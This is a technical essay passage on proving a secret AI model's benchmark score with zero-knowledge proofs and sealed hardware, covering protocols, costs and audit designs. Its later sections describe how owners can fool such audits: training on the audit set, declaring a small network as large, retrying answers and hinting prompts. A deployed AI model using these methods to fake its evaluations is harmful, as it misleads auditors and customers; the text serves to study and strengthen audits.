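Keeping the method secret also puts defenders at a disadvantage, because a proof of this kind shows an upper limit on the resources an attack needs but not how much further they could be reduced. Simon wanted to know how much safety margin remained before 2029, Google's deadline for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography, but the proof doesn't show this. Ivezic (2026), in *Google Quantum AI Achieves 10x Reduction in Resources to Break Bitcoin’s Cryptography*, warned that defenders would find it harder to make their own assessments if other teams copied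 Google's approach. After Schrottenloher's paper, Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, wrote that security teams could use the figures with confidence and that the remaining uncertainty was almost entirely about hardware. Trail of Bits adds that researchers can't build on a result they can't read, and that a zero-knowledge proof doesn't replace the normal practice of releasing the details some time after a patch.

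The timing also counts against Google's decision. An attacker can't use the circuit without a large error-correcting quantum computer. Google estimates that this would take half a million physical qubits, which Ivezic says is roughly 500 times as many as the largest devices so far have. Babbush and colleagues mention other types of hardware that could need about 100,000 or fewer, and Long and colleagues cite an estimate of as few as 10,000 for attacking a similar curve with a neutral-atom machine. But nobody has built any of these machines. The secrecy lasted two months, and it would have protected users only if it had lasted until one of them existed.

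A secret AI model might stay secret longer than Google's circuit did. Schrottenloher could reconstruct the circuit because its main idea was already published and he could test his version without special equipment. A model's weights come from a long and expensive training run, and nobody can work them out from the developer's earlier papers.

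## Proving a benchmark score while the weights stay secret

Google's proof showed that a secret circuit had passed 9,024 tests. The owner of a secret AI model could use the same kind of proof to show that the model had earned a benchmark score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for almost any neural network. The system uses zkSNARKs, short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover.

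Without such a proof, a company that keeps its weights private can invent a score. It can also test one model and sell another. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran more cleanly in official tests than on the road.

### The scheme

1. The owner saves the model in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks. A toolkit called ezkl turns it into a list of equations and produces two files, a large proving key for the owner and a small verification key for everyone else.
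2. The owner picks a benchmark and runs the model on it in the ordinary way.
3. For each question, the owner makes a proof that the secret weights W give this answer. The proof includes a hash of the weights, H(W), as a commitment.
4. The owner combines the proofs into a statement about the score and publishes it.

A reader checks the proofs and confirms that they all contain the same hash. If the proofs are valid and the hashes match, one fixed set of weights produced all the answers. This rules out the possibility that a person typed some of the answers, or that the owner relayed the questions to a model whose weights it doesn't have. An ordinary test through an API can't rule out either.

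A customer who later doubts an answer can ask the owner to prove that the model with the same hash gives that answer. The owner can reply first, save the question and answer, and make the proof afterwards. A late proof is slightly weaker because it shows that the committed model can give the answer, but not that the owner was running that model at the time.

South and colleagues describe three ways to combine the proofs:

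- **A plain bundle.** Readers see every answer and can work out other figures, such as whether a face-recognition model does worse on some groups of people. But rivals can train a copy on the answers.
- **A proof about the proofs.** The owner proves that all the separate proofs are valid and lists the answers. This costs more and still reveals them.
- **A proof of the score alone.** The second proof also compares each hidden answer with the correct one and reveals only the total. This is easy for multiple-choice questions. For programming tasks it is much harder, because the proof must also cover running the program that the model wrote.

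The proof system needs public parameters that many people generate together, each contributing secret random numbers. They could forge proofs if they all kept their secrets and pooled them, but one person deleting theirs is enough to prevent this.

In this scheme the owner may know the benchmark before committing to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the owner commit before the auditor chooses the questions, so the owner can't adjust the weights to suit them. The auditor says how it will calculate the score before the owner commits.

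### What South and colleagues tested

The table shows what one proof cost for each model, using ordinary processors without a GPU.

| Model | Weights | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 kB | 715 kB |
| Support vector machine | 30 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 23 kB | 16 MB |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 26 kB | 276 MB |
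| Small fully connected network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 kB | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 kB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of text model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 kB | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

The largest text model, nanoGPT, is a tiny imitation of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Proving a single token took 46 minutes. At that rate, proving a 100-token program would take about 77 hours, although the owner can generate the text first and then prove the tokens in parallel on several machines.

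The time needed to produce a proof depends on how many operations the model performs, which is only loosely related to its number of weights. The image generator has four times as many weights as nanoGPT but does about a quarter of the arithmetic, and its proof took a twentieth of the time. Memory was the tightest limit, because the prover has to hold the proving key. Checking a proof is much easier, and took less than three seconds for nanoGPT. South and colleagues acknowledged that their system was too slow for leading models.

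### Turning a network into equations

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime p, a number system called a finite field. Neural networks use fractions, so the prover multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 1,024, the number 0.75 becomes 768 and −0.5 becomes −512, which the prover stores as p − 512. Their product, −393,216, includes the scale twice, so the prover divides it by 1,024 to get −384, which represents −0.375.

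Rounding changes the model slightly, and the certified score is the rounded version's. The drop in score can be small. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, report that the image classifier ResNet-50 scored 76.0% after rounding, compared with 76.5% before. The owner can measure the rounded model's score before generating any proofs.

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. This needs only multiplication and addition, so it translates directly into equations in the field. Other steps don't translate directly, including the common functions ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. For these steps, the prover and verifier agree on a public table of permitted input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

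The ezkl toolkit does this with a method called logUp. It first combines each input–output pair into a single number. Let a_i be the numbers the prover looked up, t_j the entries in the table, and m_j how often the prover says it used each entry. The verifier picks a random x and checks that

Σ 1/(x − a_i) = Σ m_j/(x − t_j).

If one of the a_i is not in the table, the left side has a term that nothing on the right can match, so the two sides differ for nearly every x. The prover can therefore cover millions of lookups with one equation.

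Some steps are easier to check than to calculate. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses this for the square roots in a layer that rescales its inputs. To prove that the square root of 5,000, rounded down, is 70, the prover only has to show that 5,000 lies between 70² = 4,900 and 71² = 5,041.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. Checking the result takes far fewer. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, where

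- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4),
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8),
- C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 5), and multiplies both sides by them.

1. B × r = (5×2 + 6×5, 7×2 + 8×5) = (40, 54).
2. A × (40, 54) = (1×40 + 2×54, 3×40 + 4×54) = (148, 336).
3. C × r = (19×2 + 22×5, 43×2 + 50×5) = (148, 336).

The results agree, so the verifier accepts. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, step 3 would have given (148, 341), and the verifier would have rejected it. The verifier would miss this error only if the second random number were 0. In general, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Chen and colleagues use a 254-bit prime for p, so this bound is about 1 in 10^76.

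The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3n² multiplications for n × n matrices. When n is 4,096, that is about 1,400 times fewer than recomputing the whole product. Wang uses a closely related check that replaces the vector with the powers of a single random number. For matrices of that size, it reduces the number of equations from about 69 billion to tens of millions.

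The prover must not know r in advance, so it has to commit to C before the verifier picks r. If it knew that r would be (2, 5), it could change the bottom row of C from (43, 50) to (48, 48). Both rows give 336 when multiplied by r, because adding 5 to the first entry raises the result by 10 and subtracting 2 from the second lowers it by 10.

### The sum-check protocol

In the example, the verifier knew all three matrices. But if B holds the secret weights, the owner won't reveal it. The sum-check protocol lets the verifier check the product using only one value from each matrix.

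It starts by turning each matrix into a formula. If we number the rows and columns 0 and 1, the three matrices become

A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k, B(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y, C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy.

For example, A(1, 1) = 4 is the bottom-right entry of A. The formulas also accept numbers such as x = 2, for which the matrix has no row. If the product is right, then for all x and y

C(x, y) = A(x, 0) × B(0, y) + A(x, 1) × B(1, y).

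1. The verifier picks x = 2 and y = 3 at random. The prover states that C(2, 3) = 100.
2. The prover sends the formula g(k) = A(2, k) × B(k, 3), which works out to 40 + 18k + 2k². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks k = 4 at random and calculates g(4) = 144. It then asks for A(2, 4) and B(4, 3), which are 9 and 16, and checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

If the prover had used 51 instead of 50, it would have had to claim that C(2, 3) = 106. To pass step 2, it would need a false formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. Two different quadratic formulas agree for at most two values of k, so the false one would almost certainly fail in step 3.

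For larger matrices, the protocol writes the row and column numbers in binary and uses one round for each binary digit of k. A matrix 4,096 entries wide needs 12 rounds.

The value B(4, 3) = 16 depends on the secret weights, so the verifier can't calculate it. The owner instead uses a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove the value of a committed formula at one point. The matrix A holds the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so the claim about A(2, 4) becomes the starting point for checking the previous layer. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the verifier works backwards in this way from the model's answer until it reaches the question, which it knows. Each value from B reveals a little about the weights, so a zero-knowledge version also has to mask these values with random numbers.

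### Removing the interaction

As with Blum's protocol, only someone who took part can trust the result. The Fiat–Shamir method removes this limit by making both checks non-interactive. Whenever the protocol calls for a random number, the prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the hash instead. The owner can then publish the transcript beside the score, and anyone can later repeat the hashing and check the calculation.

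In the matrix example, the prover would calculate r by hashing its commitments, including the one to C. It could still search for a false C that passes the check with the resulting r, but every change to C produces a new r, and each attempt has only about a 1 in 10^76 chance of success. Other parts of a proof system are usually easier to attack. Assuming that the hash function is a good enough substitute for a verifier, Liang and colleagues estimate that forging one of their proofs would take roughly 2^127 steps, which is still infeasible.

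### What one proof costs

In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang released zkLLM, which does most of the proving on a GPU. It proved that LLaMA-2, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, had processed a text of 2,048 tokens correctly. The proof took just under 15 minutes to generate and was about 200 kilobytes. Running the model without a proof takes less than a tenth of a second per token, according to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead of generating such proofs at a factor of 1,000 or more.

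The next year, zkGPT cut the proving time for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, to under 25 seconds, with a proof of about 101 kilobytes. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) notes that zkGPT does not yet handle long generated texts. It also uses only a 16-core processor, according to *Sable* (2026).

ZKTorch, a system by Chen and colleagues, sacrifices speed to support a wider range of models. It handles 61 types of layer, enough for image classifiers, speech recognizers and language models. Generating a proof for one token from the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2 took 44 minutes on a 64-thread processor. The proof was 23 megabytes and took 100 seconds to check. For the slowest model, which analyses three-dimensional medical scans, one proof took six and a half days to generate and four hours to check.

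Generating proofs for small models had become much faster by 2026. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a proof for a nanoGPT with about 250,000 weights in 14 seconds on a laptop, compared with a published time of 237 seconds for ezkl and the 2,781 seconds that South and colleagues had needed. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer and links them with hashes, which lets many machines share the work. Checking all the proofs for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for 16 tokens took 104 seconds with the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds with a larger version.

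For large models, Liang and colleagues estimate proving times of 41 to 59 seconds with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds with 13 billion. They timed each type of operation separately on artificial data, filled in some values by interpolation and added up the results, so these figures don't come from running a complete proof. The owner also has to commit to the weights once, which at their rates takes about half an hour for 13 billion.

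The 131 seconds are a sixth of zkLLM's time, but for a text of 512 tokens instead of 2,048. A fairer measure divides the time by the number of weights and the number of tokens. *Sable* gives this figure for several systems in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

| System | Picoseconds per weight and token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, LLaMA-2 13B | 30.2 | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues, 13 billion weights (calculated from their estimate) | 19.6 | Yes, in the full protocol |
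| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48 to 0.75 | No |
| FlashProve, a mixture-of-experts model | 0.56 (active weights only) | Yes |

By this measure, Liang and colleagues' system is only about one and a half times as fast as zkLLM on the same type of GPU. The large gains come from Sable and FlashProve. Some of Sable's advantage comes from a newer GPU, and it isn't zero-knowledge, so the owner of a secret model couldn't use it yet. FlashProve, another system from 2026, hides the weights. Its model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and *Sable* counts only those weights.

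### A thousand answers

A benchmark with 1,000 questions needs 1,000 proofs if the owner proves each answer separately. The table shows the times above multiplied by 1,000, assuming a single machine.

| System | Model | Tokens covered | One proof | 1,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | One new token | 46 minutes | 32 days |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2 13B | 2,048 | About 15 minutes | 10 days |
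| ZKTorch | LLaMA-2 7B | 1 | 44 minutes | 31 days |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small | 16 | 104 seconds | 29 hours |
| Liang and colleagues (estimate) | 13 billion weights | 512 | 131 seconds | 36 hours |

The proofs don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. With 100 GPUs, zkLLM's ten days would become two and a half hours. The total of about 250 GPU-hours would cost $500 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which is modest for certifying a score once but far too much for every reply to a customer.

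These figures apply to multiple-choice tests, in which the model reads a long question and gives a short answer. Proofs for longer generated text take more time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that one of the best provers for complete generated texts handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine. At that rate, proving a thousand answers of 500 tokens each would take two to four days. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and at 20,000 tokens per answer the same benchmark would take 80 to 161 days.

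### Cheaper designs that give up some certainty

The simplest way to save time is to prove only some of the answers. The owner publishes all 1,000 answers and the hash of the weights, and a public lottery then picks which answers the owner must prove. With 59 checks, as in an audit of Anthropic's ledger, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the answers are fake. With zkLLM, 59 proofs take about 15 hours, compared with ten days for all 1,000. But an owner who fakes 5% of the answers without being caught can raise its score by as much as five percentage points. Reducing that to one point at the same confidence takes about 300 proofs, or three days.

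*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves only some of the layers for each answer, chosen at random after the owner has committed to the results of every layer. The paper tests this on models from GPT-2 up to a LLaMA-2 with 70 billion weights, though the largest test was a single run. A dishonest owner can compute every layer correctly except the last and then claim any output, so only one layer out of 80 needs to be false. A verifier who checks eight of the 80 catches this one time in ten. That is poor protection for a single answer, but an owner who faked 50 answers would escape detection only about one time in 200.

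The selection of layers to check must also be hard to predict. In most of the paper's tests, the prover's own commitment determines the selection, without outside randomness. A prover could then change its commitment slightly and try again until the false layer isn't selected, as a prover with a faulty circuit could in Google's test.

Anchuri and colleagues check even less. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, and each neuron calculates one number from the outputs of neurons in the previous layer.

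1. The prover commits to the number that every neuron produced.
2. The verifier picks one neuron in the last layer at random. The prover reveals its number, the numbers that went into it and the weights that connect them, and the verifier repeats the calculation.
3. The verifier picks one of those earlier neurons at random and does the same, and continues until it reaches the model's input.

The team first checked neurons at random anywhere in the network, which worked badly because two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers. Following a path back to the input worked much better, and in the team's tests it always exposed a model that behaved very differently from the promised one. The prover's extra work takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

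However, the guarantee is narrower. It covers swapping one model for a substantially different one, but a lightly altered copy might pass. Security against a prover who invents the numbers rests on experiments in which several methods of faking them failed, whereas the sum-check protocol has a mathematical bound. The method also isn't zero-knowledge. Checking a neuron with 4,096 inputs reveals 4,096 weights, so repeated audits would gradually expose the model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest ways to add secrecy, but these would make the method slower.

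### How far this is from leading models

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rated 20 methods for overseeing AI systems in use, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered. It labelled both zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers and cryptographic proofs of evaluation results "Requires R&D", meaning that important parts are missing and may take roughly five to ten years to develop. None of the four companies offered the zero-knowledge proofs, and Ansari put the extra time and computing they require at orders of magnitude beyond what would be commercially viable for leading models. Ansari considered sealed hardware closer to use.

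That judgement seems right for a service that attaches a proof to every reply. It may be too pessimistic for a score that the owner certifies once, because a one-time proof can be allowed to take days. If FlashProve's rate held for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, proving a thousand texts of 1,000 tokens each would take about 16 hours on one GPU, though a model of that size would need far more memory than one GPU has. *Sable* reports that rate for texts of 1,024 tokens, at which attention, the step that compares each token with the others, is a small part of the work. The work for attention grows roughly with the square of the text's length, so proving the long reasoning of current models would take much more computation.

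### What stays public

The proof hides the weights but usually reveals the architecture, meaning the model's types of layer and how they fit together. The proof's equations follow the structure of the network, so anyone who has them can tell an image classifier from a language model. South and colleagues think future versions could hide some details, such as the number of layers, but the proofs would be larger. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the auditor knows the full architecture from the start. Revealing the architecture may not matter for a model with a well-known design, but companies often treat the size and structure of their leading models as trade secrets.

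Google avoided this problem because its public program took the circuit's whole design as secret input. A similar program could in principle do the same with a model's architecture, but simulating a whole network step by step would greatly increase the amount of computation needed, which is already large.

Readers normally see the benchmark questions too. An owner can hide them and publish only a hash of the test, but South and colleagues note that a score on an unknown test means nothing by itself. It can still allow comparisons, for instance showing that a new model did better than an old one on the same hidden questions. A trusted organisation could also keep a test private, as ARC Prize does with some of its tasks. The owner would still need to see the questions to make the proofs, unless the organisation ran the model itself.

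## What a valid proof of a score leaves open

A zero-knowledge proof of a benchmark score can be valid and still mislead people about the model. Two studies from July 2026 show this without breaking any cryptography. Luck and colleagues certified models that did well on the audit questions and badly on new questions of the same kind. Gong, Liu and Li (*Hollow-LLM Attack*, 2026) produced valid proofs for a large model while doing only the computation of a small one.

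### A model that has seen the audit set

Luck and colleagues return to their example of an insurance company that decides claims with a secret model. The company saves money whenever it rejects a claim. An auditor sends the company claims with known correct decisions and will certify the model if it gets more than 95% of them right. If the company sees these claims before it commits to a model, it can train one that decides them correctly and rejects almost everything else. The proof of the score is still valid, because the model did decide those claims correctly. The commitment doesn't help either, since the company never swaps the model.

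The team tested this on decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a series of questions about the input, such as whether a person's income is above some figure. The six public datasets covered subjects such as employment, credit and crime, and the audit sets had 500 or 1,000 records. In one case a model scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on new records from the same source. The second score is worse than a coin toss would get on yes-or-no questions, because the team had trained the model to be wrong outside the audit set. In another experiment, models gave men and women nearly equal results on the audit data, but on other data the models' decisions depended almost entirely on sex.

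Two defences that an auditor might try don't work. A proof that the company trained the model properly on its committed data would be valid but wouldn't help, because the fault is in the data. The auditor could also compare the training data with the audit data statistically, but Luck and colleagues prove that a company can get past a broad class of such comparisons, including a standard test of whether two averages differ. The company also doesn't need the whole audit set, since knowing a small fraction of it was enough to distort the results.

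The evidence for neural networks is preliminary, and the main experiments used small models and tabular data. But a language model with billions of weights has enough capacity to memorize a thousand answers. Its owner probably wouldn't want to make it fail elsewhere. An owner who trained it on the answers could get a valid proof of a 99% score for a model that gets 60% of new questions right.

### What the proof is about

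In these schemes, soundness covers only the claim that the committed model reached a certain score on a particular set of questions. People who read the certificate want to know how the model would do on other questions. They can estimate this from the score only if the auditor chose the test questions independently of the model. The spot-check formula depends on the same condition.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy and found six at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, the risk depends on how people use them. The papers proposing those three don't say when the owner first sees the test data, but they suggest using public datasets, which the owner would know in advance. In the other three, the owner supplies the data the certificate depends on.

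In one of the schemes that resist the attack, by Daniel Kang and colleagues, the owner commits to the model, the customer commits to the test set, and both deposit money. The customer then reveals the test set, and the owner loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy. The customer's commitment also protects the owner, because the customer can't pick harder questions later. But the scheme doesn't formally guarantee how the model will do on other data.

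### Commit, then sample, then prove

Luck and colleagues propose a definition of security that concerns the whole distribution of questions. Let ℓ be the share of all possible questions, weighted by how often they occur, that the model gets wrong. The auditor sets a permitted error rate t and a margin δ. A secure scheme must meet these conditions:

- **Completeness:** an honest owner whose model has ℓ ≤ t almost always passes.
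- **Soundness:** a model with ℓ > t + 2δ almost always fails, whatever the owner does.

The commitment must also be binding and the proof zero-knowledge. Models with error rates between t and t + 2δ may pass or fail. Some gap of this kind is unavoidable, because the auditor sees only a finite sample. The repaired protocol has three steps:

1. The owner commits to the model. If the certificate also concerns the training data, the owner commits to that too.
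2. The auditor draws n new questions at random and sends them to the owner.
3. The owner proves in zero knowledge that the committed model gets at most a share t + δ of them wrong.

The order matters because the questions don't exist for the owner until the model is fixed. The probability of wrongly failing a good model, or of wrongly passing a bad one, is at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

Suppose the auditor permits a 5% error rate and uses 10,000 questions with a margin of two percentage points, so a model passes if it gets at most 7% of the questions wrong. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less has less than a 0.1% chance of failing, and one with a true error rate above 9% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. The table shows how the gap between these two error rates depends on the number of questions, for the same 0.1% risk.

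| Questions | Gap between a model that should pass and one that should fail |
|---|---|
| 120 | 36 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 12 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 4 percentage points |
| 40,000 | 2 percentage points |

The first row matches the size of ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set. The formula is conservative because it covers every possible error rate. A calculation for models that rarely make mistakes would give narrower gaps. Even so, high precision requires many proofs, and at zkLLM's speed, 10,000 proofs would take more than 100 days on one GPU.

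The protocol also works only for properties that an auditor can check on new questions. Luck and colleagues have no comparable fix for a certificate that the training method protected the privacy of people in the training data. The owner has to choose that data and can weaken the protection by including some people's records several times.

### Why a test set wears out

The owner needs the questions to produce the proofs, so after one audit it can train its next model on them. If the auditor reuses the set, the auditor is in the same position as the insurance auditor. Reusing even part of the set can still inflate the score. If a fifth of the questions are old, a new model that has memorized their answers and gets 70% of the new questions right will score 76%.

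Repeated attempts can inflate a score even if the owner never looks at the questions. Suppose an owner has 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 80% of all possible questions right, and tests them on the same 1,000 questions. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will typically score about 82% by luck. Its expected score on a new set of questions would still be 80%.

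Fresh questions for every attempt prevent memorization, but the auditor still has to count the attempts. If a bad model has a 0.1% chance of passing each audit, an owner who submits 100 bad models has nearly a 10% chance that at least one passes.

Soundness therefore requires a steady supply of fresh data, which is hard for an auditor to provide. A monthly audit with 10,000 questions requires 120,000 new questions a year, all with reliable answers. Their writers must keep them secret, including from AI services that might retain them, until the owner has committed. The questions must also come from the same distribution each time, or a higher score could reflect easier questions instead of a better model.

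For some tasks, producing new test questions takes almost no effort. Google's checking program could generate any number of pairs of curve points and calculate the correct sums. Questions that need experts are much harder to replace. First Proof obtained ten new problems for each batch, and solving all ten would show with 95% confidence only that a system can solve more than about 74% of such problems.

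Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives to collecting new questions. The first is secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. This could keep the questions hidden from the owner during the audit, so the auditor could reuse them, but it would require further cryptography. The second is to check the answers that customers receive once the model is in use. Customers' questions are new by nature, but the certificate comes too late for anyone who wants to know about the model before using it. For an accuracy audit, someone must also find out the correct answers.

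### A small model behind a large declaration

Gong and colleagues consider schemes in which the owner publishes the architecture and commits to the weights. A valid proof shows that the committed weights give a particular answer, but not how the owner calculated it.

An owner can therefore declare a large network but choose weights that make most of it redundant, so that a smaller network gives exactly the same answers. Similarly, multiplying 100 numbers takes 99 multiplications, but someone who knows which 90 of them are 1 needs only nine. The owner can use the smaller network to answer customers' questions and, if an auditor asks for a proof, produce one for the large network.

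Gong and colleagues tested this with a model that has six layers and a width of 512, so it represents each token with 512 numbers. They declared it as a model with twice as many layers and twice the width. The table gives times relative to the small model.

| | Small model | Small model declared as large | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared layers | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Declared width | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
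| Time to read the prompt | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Time to generate text | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Time to produce the proof | 1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Size of the proof | 45.6 kB | 88.3 kB | 88.3 kB |

The test models were tiny and ran on a desktop computer, but algebra guarantees that the answers are equal whatever the model's size. The proofs also didn't reveal which version was used, since both versions satisfy the same public equations.

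The method saves work only when the owner answers customers without proving each answer. Declaring a larger size made proofs take almost five times as long to produce. An owner who wanted to certify a benchmark score once, with a proof for every question, would do more work by using it.

### When size matters

The deception mostly doesn't matter for a claim about ability. If the owner commits to the weights first and the model then gets 90% of fresh questions right, it has that ability, even if only a small fraction of the weights do useful work.

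A model's size matters when people use it as a substitute for evidence. A customer may pay more for a larger model, an investor may take size as a sign of how much training the company can afford, and someone else may assume that a model with hundreds of billions of weights will do well on untested tasks. Proofs of this kind confirm only that the answers fit the declared architecture, but Gong and colleagues found that glossaries from the cryptocurrency companies Ledger and CoinGecko describe them as confirming details such as a model's size.

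If an owner declares a small architecture and proves that it answered fresh questions well, a network of that size is enough to produce those answers. The owner therefore can't pass off a large model's answers as a small model's unless the small model can give them too, although an owner can still make a small model look large.

It is unclear how often providers would exaggerate in this way. The reviewers who accepted Gong and colleagues' paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy called the motive weak. Many customers judge a model by its answers, and the reviewers noted that customers might notice a large exaggeration, while a small one might save little money. Gong and colleagues reply that even small savings add up for a service with many users.

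The proofs themselves may offer no complete remedy. An owner could prove that its weights are not all zero, but other weights might make the network just as redundant, and ruling them all out may be very difficult. Auditors could send unexpected difficult prompts or ask the owner to switch off parts of the network and see whether the answers change. These tests make cheating riskier but don't rule it out. Sealed hardware that the verifier trusts could instead monitor which computation the owner runs.

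### When a hash replaces the verifier

Both studies assume that the proof system is sound. For proofs that anyone can check later, soundness usually depends on the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces the verifier with a hash. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that the replacement can fail for systems based on GKR, a protocol that checks a computation layer by layer with sum-check. For any hash function, they can construct a computation for which the non-interactive proof system accepts a false statement, according to *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026).

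The interactive protocol remains sound, because nobody can design a computation around coin tosses that the verifier hasn't made yet. When a hash function replaces the coin tosses, someone can design a computation around it, because the function is a public program. Security estimates such as that of Liang and colleagues assume that the hash is as good as random numbers. The 2025 result means that this assumption can't hold for every computation.

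Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the result as exciting in theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks, because the computations are highly contrived. That seems reasonable for an ordinary neural network, whose structure has nothing to do with the hash. But the owner of a secret model may also write the equations that represent its architecture, and could design them to permit an attack. An auditor could reduce this risk by deriving the equations itself from a standard description of the network.

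Cryptographers are also looking for a general fix. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, work towards a version of the transformation that stays secure with a real hash function instead of an idealized source of random numbers. A single auditor can avoid the problem by supplying the random numbers itself. The 2026 paper on GKR proves its bounds only for the interactive protocol and makes no claim about the non-interactive one.

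### Prompts, retries and the choice of benchmark

A proof of inference takes the prompt as given. If someone adds a hint to a difficult question, the proof is still valid, because it correctly shows that the model answered the prompt containing the hint. Readers can notice the hint if the owner publishes the full prompts, but not if the owner publishes only a proof of the total score. The auditor can prevent this by fixing the exact wording of every prompt, including the general instructions, before the test.

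Tasks with many steps are harder to control because the harness writes a new prompt after each step. Separate proofs of the model's replies don't show whether a program or a person wrote the next prompt. The owner would also have to commit to the harness and prove that it ran as promised.

The owner might also generate several answers and prove only the best. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts about 97% of the time. If the owner can recognize the correct answer, it can raise a score of 30% to about 97%, with a valid proof for every answer. The setting that Gong and colleagues study prevents retries by using a public, committed random seed, which determines every random choice the model makes. The seed has to be fixed before the owner can try different seeds.

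Even without hints or retries, the proof certifies only a score, and someone still has to decide what that score measures. Errors in a benchmark's answer key affect the certified score, and GSM8K's key probably contains some. Luck and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the distribution the auditor samples from. An insurance model certified on car claims might do badly on claims after a flood, and solving new puzzles of one kind doesn't show that a model can reason in general.

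## Testing a secret model inside sealed hardware

To make a zero-knowledge proof of a score, the owner has to see the questions and do far more computing than the answers alone require. Sealed hardware can avoid both problems. The owner sends encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends encrypted questions, to a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes as a protected slice of a processor and its memory. The chip decrypts the weights and questions inside the enclave, runs the test at close to normal speed and releases only the score. It also signs an attestation, a statement about which program and data it is running. The company that operates the machine is not supposed to be able to read the enclave's memory or change its program.

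### How attestation works

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

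Before an evaluator sends its secret questions, the following happens:

1. The enclave starts up. Each layer of software hashes the next one before running it.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the public encryption key and a random number that the evaluator has just supplied.
3. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
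4. The evaluator compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
5. If everything matches, the evaluator encrypts the questions so that only this enclave can decrypt them.

The model's owner makes the same checks before sending the weights.

Step 4 works only if the evaluator knows which software a hash belongs to. Developers can publish their source code and make sure it always builds to exactly the same file, so anyone can rebuild the software and compare hashes. This isn't possible for the chip's firmware, which is secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

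### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that covers everything from the audit to a customer's later use of the model:

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the marking program, and keep both secret from the model's owner.
2. If the model is too large, the owner loads it into an enclave that compresses it by storing the weights less precisely. An attestation records the hashes of both versions.
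3. The owner and the auditor check the attestation of a new enclave and send it their encrypted files.
4. The enclave runs the model and the marking program in a closed-off area, where they can't interfere with the rest of its software. The marking program produces a single result.
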